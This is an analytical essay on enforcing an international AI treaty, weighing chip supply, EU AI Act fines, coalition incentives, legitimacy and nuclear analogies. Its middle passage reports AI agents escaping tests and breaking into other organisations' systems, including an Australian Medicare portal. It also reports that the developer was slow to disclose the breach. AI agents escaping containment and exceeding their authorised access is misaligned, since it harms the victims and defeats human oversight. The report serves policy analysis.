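| Supplier | When a cut-off would start to hurt | Possible American response | Possible Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 12 to 18 months without servicing, longer for a ban on new machines | Withhold American parts | Stop buying, and withhold rare earths |
| Taiwan | A few months | Withdraw military support | Blockade or invasion |
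| South Korea | A few months | Tariffs, and withdrawal of troops | Stop buying, and close Korean factories in China |
| Japan | Weeks to months | Tariffs, and withdrawal of troops | Stop buying, and withhold rare earths |

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, thinks that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but that using it would be "economically suicidal". He adds in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that they might try it anyway if advanced AI left them desperate enough. A supplier could gain more by using the threat to bargain before a treaty exists. The Netherlands, for example, could ask for a seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council in exchange for enforcing the embargo on everyone else.

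### Fining and questioning the companies

A government that cannot punish the United States can still penalize American companies that want to sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a company, test a model itself if the answers are inadequate, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company for poor safety precautions €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

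Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which the company might accept as a cost of staying ahead. Losing the European market would cost it $10 billion a year. That is a much stronger threat, but it would also deprive European businesses of tools they rely on.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August it sent one set of requests about security, outside testing and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled the first ones "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems,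 nobody has to answer a simple request. The companies that received the safety questions answered them, so the distinction has not mattered yet.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said formal investigations could follow.

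These cases also exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, but the agents in these cases came from tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Even if the courts accept this, the Act would do little to enforce an AI treaty. A banned training run breaks the treaty before there is any product to sell, and it need not affect Europe if nothing escapes. The Act also exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes.

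Leicht doubts that Europe could enforce even these rules if they became a real burden, because American companies would ask their government for help. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. Those rules were much milder than a ban on training a frontier model.

Australia had no comparable law when an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address. OpenAI said the agent had not seen personal health records. It has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

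A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the head of the company, declined to come. Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and tells victims at once, even when it does not yet understand what happened. OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon also said the company would support a law requiring such reports.

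OpenAI's agreement to faster reporting is a decent result for a committee that could fine nobody, although the company was already under pressure in several countries over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. By the time of the hearing, Australia had not penalised OpenAI. It was still considering a reporting law while also hoping for American investment in AI. OpenAI could agree easily because faster reporting is a small burden, but it would find a demand to stop training much harder to accept.

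### A coalition of middle powers

No single supplier or market is likely to make a superpower give up superintelligence. In 2025 Amadori and co-authors, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, therefore proposed that middle powers act together, by which they meant countries with some influence in world affairs but no realistic chance of winning an AI race.

Under the plan, an agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members then stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider carries out more dangerous AI research, all members respond together when it crosses red lines fixed in advance. They first tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.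 In an extreme case, they may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim has the same legal weakness as the one in the MIRI draft.

A superpower can avoid these measures by joining and accepting inspections like those in the MIRI draft. Amadori and co-authors hope that each new member will make it more expensive to stay outside. If the United States joined, for instance, China would face an embargo by nearly the whole developed world. Unlike MAIM, the plan relies mainly on trade, and its sponsors would not need the ability to carry out sabotage.

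The population threshold is hard to meet. The EU and Britain alone produce a little over 20% of world output at market exchange rates, but even with Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, they would have only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds. Without India, the rich countries would need several large developing ones, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Neither threshold measures control over chips, so the coalition could in principle begin without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Its export controls would then be much weaker.

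Each country would also be tempted to free-ride and leave the cost to the others. Let k be the amount by which one country's membership raises the chance of success, H the harm it expects from superintelligence, and J what joining would cost it in lost trade and retaliation. It gains by joining when

k × H > J

Imagine 25 similar countries that each expect $10,000 billion of harm. Together they would raise the chance of stopping superintelligence by ten percentage points, or 0.4 points each, and joining would cost each of them $100 billion. A country deciding alone compares a benefit of

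0.004 × 10,000 = $40 billion

with a cost of $100 billion, and stays out. Yet if all 25 joined, each would gain $1,000 billion for the same $100 billion.

The thresholds partly solve this. If the agreement starts only when all 25 have signed, each signature decides whether the coalition forms, and no state pays if it doesn't. k becomes ten percentage points, and signing is clearly worthwhile. But once the agreement is in force, members again have a reason to leave, because a member that left would save $100 billion and lose only $40 billion. One author has acknowledged that the first version did not deal with this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed $60 billion, and the remaining members would have to be willing to impose it on a friendly state.

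Many of the likely members also rely on American protection. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed when Ukraine accepted its ceasefire proposal. Governments in Warsaw or Seoul would have to consider whether they could withstand a similar cutoff. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* calls for middle powers to build a framework for AI safety, but in close cooperation with Silicon Valley. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, explains that a middle power might instead align itself with a superpower to get advanced technology quickly, as the United Arab Emirates did, without paying to develop its own.

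*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by Amadori's group, uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for an ally's bet that its patron will build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a great-power war. Even if all of that happens, the patron can then do whatever it likes to the ally. This is a good argument against relying on a patron, but it will persuade only governments that think superintelligence is coming. A government worried about an invasion in the next five years may reasonably rely on a patron anyway.

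The coalition would share the cost of retaliation, but the United States could retaliate against one member at a time. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. European countries did better together in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight of them with tariffs over Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days, after their governments had discussed a joint response and stock markets had fallen. But Greenland was worth much less to him than world leadership in AI, and the countries he threatened were defending one another's territory.

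Leicht objects that the plan commits countries to everything at once, offers large rewards to defectors and has no way to back down. The first and last points seem a little unfair, since the sanctions rise in steps and a target can end them by accepting inspections. But he is right about the defectors. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers use their leverage to secure access to frontier AI, and then to ensure that American superintelligence refuses to crush them. Each government would have to do less under this plan, so it is more likely to happen. But it would do nothing to stop superintelligence, and middle powers would find it very hard to check that another country's AI would refuse.

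Amadori and co-authors expect that a superpower that thought superintelligence was close would accept even complete isolation for a while, and could replace foreign chip suppliers within a few years. The coalition would therefore have to form early, when fewer governments are frightened enough to join.

### Which violations are within reach

| Violation | Withholding supplies | Fines and exclusion | Coalition |
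|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells a poorly tested model in Europe | Far too blunt | Yes | Not needed |
| A company trains a banned model with its government's approval | Too slow for a single run | Only if it values foreign customers more than the model | Perhaps, if sanctions hurt the government |
| A great power openly adds more chips than the treaty allows | Yes, after some months | No | Yes, more strongly |
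| A state secretly trains a banned model on chips it already has | No | No | Only after someone finds it |

Smaller states can do little about the last case because the chips are already in place. Epoch's figures suggest that the United States has computing power equal to roughly 30 million H100s. If the government secretly took 1% of that, about 300,000 H100s, and ran them at half their peak speed, it could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in around two hours. A run of 10^27 operations would take about eleven weeks, and a Taiwanese embargo that began on the first day would hardly affect it.

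Smaller states could still help to detect such a project. Countries at the centre of an economic network can use it to gather information as well as to cut others off, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Dutch and Taiwanese companies have records of how many machines and chips they have sold and to whom, which inspectors could compare with a great power's declarations. Those records would help less in China, where Huawei already sells chips made in Chinese factories, and less still if those factories replaced their Dutch machines with Chinese ones.

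## Whether an unequally enforced treaty can be legitimate

A small state could do very little if the United States secretly trained a banned model, but the United States could cut that state off from chips for doing the same. The small state's government may reasonably ask why it should obey. This is a question about legitimacy, an institution's right to make rules and expect compliance. People also call an institution legitimate when most of those under its rules believe it has that right, whether or not it does.

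A treaty can treat states unequally in its rules or in its enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others to have any. The MIRI draft agreement sets the same training ceilings for everyone, but other states could enforce them far more easily on Kenya than on China. The draft also has some unequal rules, since only American and Chinese inspectors can refuse a training run, and only their governments sit on the Executive Council at first.

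Equal ceilings have some value even when nobody can enforce them on the strongest states. If China trained a model with 10^25 operations, Kenya could say that China had broken the treaty. It cannot say that about China's nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid. But uneven enforcement is harder to fix than an unequal rule. Members can demand that a rule be amended, but no amendment will redistribute the chips, wealth and warheads that make enforcement uneven.

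### The disarmament bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how states have reacted to unequal rules over half a century. In Article VI, all members, including the nuclear powers, promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but set no deadline. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thinks the treaty's legitimacy rests largely on this bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more.

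India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After its 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "Against Nuclear Apartheid" against permanently dividing countries into those allowed the bomb and those denied it. The complaint was fair, but it also suited a government that wanted the bomb. India did not take part when other states later negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons for all countries.

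The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of fewer than 60,000 people where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the promise in court. In 2014 it sued all nine nuclear-armed states in the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so those cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court therefore never ruled whether any of these states had broken its promise.

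In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. More than 70 states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. The ban has not removed any warheads. The states behind it were protesting, but they stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not start building bombs. They wrote the second treaty to shame the states that had not kept their side of the first. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) describes nonproliferation as a largely uncontroversial goal. States can evidently accept a treaty's aim and still resent its terms for decades.

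Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would stop when everyone else did, which avoids the main defect of the nuclear bargain. A smaller version of that defect could easily develop, because the draft sets no date for admitting other states to the Executive Council or for giving them access to computing.

### Sovereign equality and consent

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the United Nations on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", but the Charter also gives five of them a veto. When smaller states objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco, Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up a copy of the draft and told them they would be doing the same to the Charter if they voted the veto down.

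In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson argues that since 1815 the great powers have repeatedly written their privileges into international law, usually with some consent from other states. He calls such arrangements "legalised hegemony". He also distinguishes three meanings of sovereign equality. Formal equality is equality before a court. Legislative equality means that states have an equal part in making law and that new law binds only those who accept it. Existential equality is a state's right to exist and to choose its own form of government.

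By these measures, the MIRI draft mostly preserves existential equality, since protective actions may not seize territory or overthrow a government. It does much worse on legislative equality. The Council must send the other members any proposed amendment with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect when the Council's two member governments agree, so a country that joined could acquire new obligations against its will. Amendments to the UN Charter also bind states that voted against them, but they need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

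States that never join can appeal to Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Members could still refuse to sell chips to such a state without claiming any authority over it, since a country generally has no right to buy another's chips. Bombing its data centres, however, would need some justification outside the treaty, and the draft's claim of self-defence is doubtful.

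A treaty signed under pressure can still be legally binding. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. Developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic pressure too, but they settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure without voiding treaties signed under it. A government that joined an AI treaty only to escape an embargo would therefore probably be bound by it, though its signature would be poor evidence that it thought the terms fair.

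### Why small states might gain anyway

A superintelligence that escaped control could kill people in Kenya as easily as in California. Kenya therefore has a reason to want the limits enforced on anyone, including itself, and may prefer an unequally enforced treaty to no treaty.

To see how much it might gain, let a be the chance that the two leading powers cause a catastrophe and b the chance that anyone else does. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

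1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The percentages below are invented.

| Situation | a (leading powers) | b (everyone else) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Limits enforced only on others | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| The same, but the leading powers become less careful | 15% | 1% | 15.9% |
| The leading powers comply too | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |

In the second row, partial enforcement makes Kenya safer, although most of the danger remains. In the third row, Kenya would have been better off without the treaty. This could happen if the two powers used the treaty to eliminate competitors and cheap imitators while their own companies carried on. Eliminating competitors could also make Kenya safer, since a leader with nobody close behind has less reason to hurry. So the argument that uneven enforcement protects small states depends heavily on what the leading powers do with their privileged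 position.

A burglar is still guilty even if the police let a richer burglar go. Likewise, if training a certain model would endanger everyone, a small state should not train it even if a large state already has. But this does not show that the large state has the right to give the small one orders.

### Applying Buchanan and Keohane's standards

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane try to define when an institution has the right to give orders in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that legitimacy should be easier to achieve than justice, because governments disagree about justice and still need institutions that work. States have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, even rules they do not think are good. An AI treaty would need this kind of support for its disputed details, such as whether the ceiling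 should be 10^24 or 10^25 operations.

They do not think a government's signature is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimate authority to pass on, and a weak democracy that would suffer badly outside an institution has not really chosen to join. Their example is the World Trade Organization, and a chip embargo would put similar pressure on a small country. They want democratic states to keep giving their consent and suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty. The MIRI draft has no such step, and a member that changed its mind would have to give up its chip clusters to leave.

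To be minimally morally acceptable, a legitimate institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and liberty. The training ceilings violate none of these rights, but the research restrictions are more intrusive. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, check their employment and place auditors in some organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent abuse, and the draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers. Strikes on data centres could kill people, but one mistaken strike would not necessarily be a persistent violation. As written, the draft probably meets this standard.

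**Comparative benefit.** The institution must provide something that states could not readily get without it, and no feasible alternative should be much better. The benefit is obvious to anyone who shares MIRI's fear of extinction, but someone who thinks the danger is tiny will see mostly drawbacks. Even a government that shares the fear might think a treaty with a larger Council or outside judges would protect it just as well, and then the small Council would count against the draft.

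**Institutional integrity** means that an institution does what it claims to do. Buchanan and Keohane cite evidence that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons, a problem very close to uneven enforcement. They would also presume an institution illegitimate if its own procedures predictably defeated its goals. The draft is weakest on this standard, because the two countries most able to build superintelligence can each block a finding against themselves. Its defenders can correctly reply that monitoring and protective actions do not need the Council's approval, but a treaty whose enforcement works only by going around its own governing body does not look very trustworthy.

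**Accountability** requires that someone be able to judge the institution's performance and penalize it for failing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has been very accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The draft has the same fault. The Council appoints the head of the technical body and can recall him. Other members can send recommendations, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can also invite some members, whom it chooses, to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

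Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to have enough information to criticise the institution and even its aims. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The head of the technical body may publish details if doing so might reduce the risk of extinction, but much would have to remain secret, since a full inspection report could help someone steal a model. The Council could at least publish how many inspections it had refused and where.

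An institution can fail one of these tests and still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and the institution can correct its faults. The MIRI draft has a decent case on the first condition, since the alternative might be extinction, but a weaker one on the second, because only the Council can amend the treaty. The tests may also be too lenient here, because Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that generally do not wield coercive power, while the draft authorises air strikes. The case for letting the treaty set ceilings seems fairly good, but the case for letting its two leading members judge their own use of force seems poor.

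### Does hypocrisy reduce compliance?

An unfair treaty could still work well. Whether perceived hypocrisy makes other states less likely to comply is a factual question, and the best evidence again comes from nuclear weapons.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the common belief that the United States must change its own arsenal to stop other states from building theirs. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, he compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with what other states did. He found no evidence that the arsenal's size affected whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the Security Council. Different ways of measuring the arsenal gave the same result.

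In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) compared the arguments on both sides, without a statistical test, and reached a different conclusion. He thinks signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation, though the effect is likely to be modest and other factors also matter. His main reason is that it is unfair for the nuclear powers to keep asking other states to accept new obligations, such as stricter inspections, when they haven't kept their own earlier promise to disarm. People who feel cheated sometimes refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them.

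In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, published in International Security, Knopf argues that non-nuclear states judge the nuclear powers less by their warhead counts than by signs that they intend to give the weapons up eventually, such as American ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. If so, the part of Kroenig's evidence that comes from studying arsenal size would miss much of what non-nuclear states care about. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) objects that Kroenig's study also leaves out where the United States deploys its conventional forces, which other states are more likely to fear.

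There are also very few cases to study. Scheinman (2021) notes that forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 nuclear-armed states, but that the number had not grown in thirty years, because South Africa left the group and North Korea joined it. Suppose that four states would normally start a weapons programme in some period, and that sincere disarmament would cut this to two. Even without any disarmament, chance alone would produce two or fewer programmes about 24% of the time:

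e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24

A real effect of this size could easily go undetected. The Security Council votes provide more data, but a state's vote may reflect payment rather than belief. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% while it has a seat on the Council.

Cutting arsenals could even do harm if allies then doubted American protection and built their own weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) introduce a set of studies on how nuclear policies affect proliferation. One supports the idea that security guarantees make the protected state less likely to want a bomb. But Knopf argues that allies judge a guarantee mostly by their relationship with the United States, not by the number of American warheads.

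Brazil is the clearest example of the resistance Knopf describes. It has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, and it said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has secrets to protect in its enrichment plant. It has not built a bomb, and more than 140 other states have accepted the protocol.

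On balance, hypocrisy probably does not make many states break a treaty they would otherwise keep. Its more likely effect is that they help less with enforcing it on others. In the deterrence condition, this would lower both r, the chance that others act, and L, the loss they inflict. The chip-importing state in the earlier example complied because it expected to lose $28.8 billion by cheating and gain only $20 billion. If the chance of detection stayed at 0.6 but resentment reduced r from 0.8 to 0.6, and a few countries kept trading so that L fell from 60 to 50, the expected loss would be

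0.6 × 0.6 × 50 = $18 billion

and the state would cheat. So even a modest effect could matter to a treaty that depends on customs officers in many countries looking for smuggled chips.

### What the remedies would cost

Some ways of making an AI treaty fairer would hardly weaken it. The best is probably to inspect the great powers first and most. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, so it makes sense for most inspectors to be there too. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any member's territory, so the limit is the same for a country with two data centres as for one with thousands. A cap that rose with a country's computing power would be fairer and more useful. Scher and colleagues would also allow less invasive monitoring of sensitive sites such as military data centres, though they admit this might look unfair. It would mostly benefit states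 with large militaries. Removing this privilege would let inspectors see more secrets, which could make the United States and China less willing to sign.

If every member has a veto, each added seat makes a treaty's limits harder to change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a better system. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered if it includes most of the developing members and most of the developed ones, and the change binds everyone. An AI treaty could let the United States and China tighten its limits together but give the other members a vote on loosening them. The two countries could then act quickly in an emergency but could not loosen the limits just because it suited them both. The drawback is that they might hesitate to tighten limits that would be hard to loosen again.

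It is less clear how to count the votes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that if states should make international law by fair agreement, as the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds, equal votes would be illegitimate when states have unequal stakes. The stakes clearly differ in trade talks. Extinction would kill everyone, which favours counting people equally, but one vote per state would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India.

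An expiry date would give smaller states a chance to bargain again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had one, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, in return for promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. States signed that treaty the next year, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect. Letting an AI treaty's restrictions expire on a fixed date could be disastrous, because the danger might not have passed and governments would prepare to race as the date approached. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in making AI safe. Letting the Council's privileges expire while the ceilings stayed in force would be safer. After ten years, say, the United States and China would lose their reserved seats unless most of the other members renewed them.

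Whether sharing the benefits is safe depends on what members share. A study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, one of those introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig, found that states receiving certain kinds of nuclear assistance from the IAEA were more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing chips could create a similar risk. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would instead give new members access to the coalition's own computing clusters for socially beneficial work. This is safer because the coalition can see and stop what they do, but that control also leaves them as dependent as before. The Montreal Protocol was more generous. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, money from a fund, and half the seats on the fund's committee. Every member of the United Nations has joined. But the chemicals had affordable substitutes, and allowing ten extra years of superintelligence research would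 defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

Independent review of the use of force would delay an attack. If scientists from countries without frontier AI had two weeks to examine the evidence first, the review would take less than a fifth of the roughly eleven weeks needed for the longer secret training run in the previous section. The violator might move its chips in the meantime, and if inspectors found the run in its last week, the review would have to come after the attack. The scientists also could not stop a great power that had decided to attack. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq while UN inspectors were asking for more time, but their reports still let everyone else see how weak the evidence was.

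Buchanan and Keohane made a related proposal in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A government that wanted to attack would first have to agree to let an impartial body review the case afterwards. The attackers would pay if the attack proved unjustified, and governments that had opposed it would help bear the cost if it proved justified.

Compensation now depends a great deal on who the victim is. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The year before, American missiles had destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on the suspicion that it was making a chemical used in nerve gas. The evidence was poor, but the United States resisted Sudan's request for a UN investigation and paid nothing. An American appeals court dismissed the owner's lawsuit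 in 2010 because it considered the strike a political question.

The members of an AI treaty could avoid this by having the United States and China pay into a fund beforehand, from which independent judges would compensate the victims of mistaken attacks. The fund would hardly discourage a justified attack. In the earlier example of a raid on a small state, which had an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of having to pay $1 billion would raise the expected cost from $5 billion to $5.1 billion. The harm needed to justify the raid would rise from $6.25 billion only to

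5.1 / 0.8 ≈ $6.4 billion

This drawback seems minor compared with the benefit of making governments check their evidence, but the two would have to agree that someone else could find them at fault.

### What smaller states ask for at the United Nations

Smaller states have so far asked for rather different things. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of the seven major AI governance initiatives it examined outside the United Nations. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating two bodies open to all regions, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. One is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The other is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from the same country. In February 2026 the Assembly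 approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Developing countries mostly want computing power, training for their own experts, data in their own languages and a say in the rules. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion fund to help them. Neither UN body can inspect a data centre or punish anyone. The panel deals only with civilian AI and may not prescribe policy. The American government dislikes even this limited role. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

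Smaller states ask for limits on weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and more than 120 have supported negotiating a treaty on them. A halt to superintelligence has no comparable support among governments. At least for now, this makes it less likely that other countries will join because they understand the danger, as Scher and colleagues hope, and more likely that they would join to get access to computing power.

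The draft would still allow much of what these countries want. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each of its adjustable numbers and each piece of text. A government that took an existing open model with 7 billion such numbers and trained it further on 100 billion pieces of text in its own language would need

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 operations

which is below the level that needs permission. If it wanted to build a model of that size from scratch on a trillion pieces of text, it would need ten times as many operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve.
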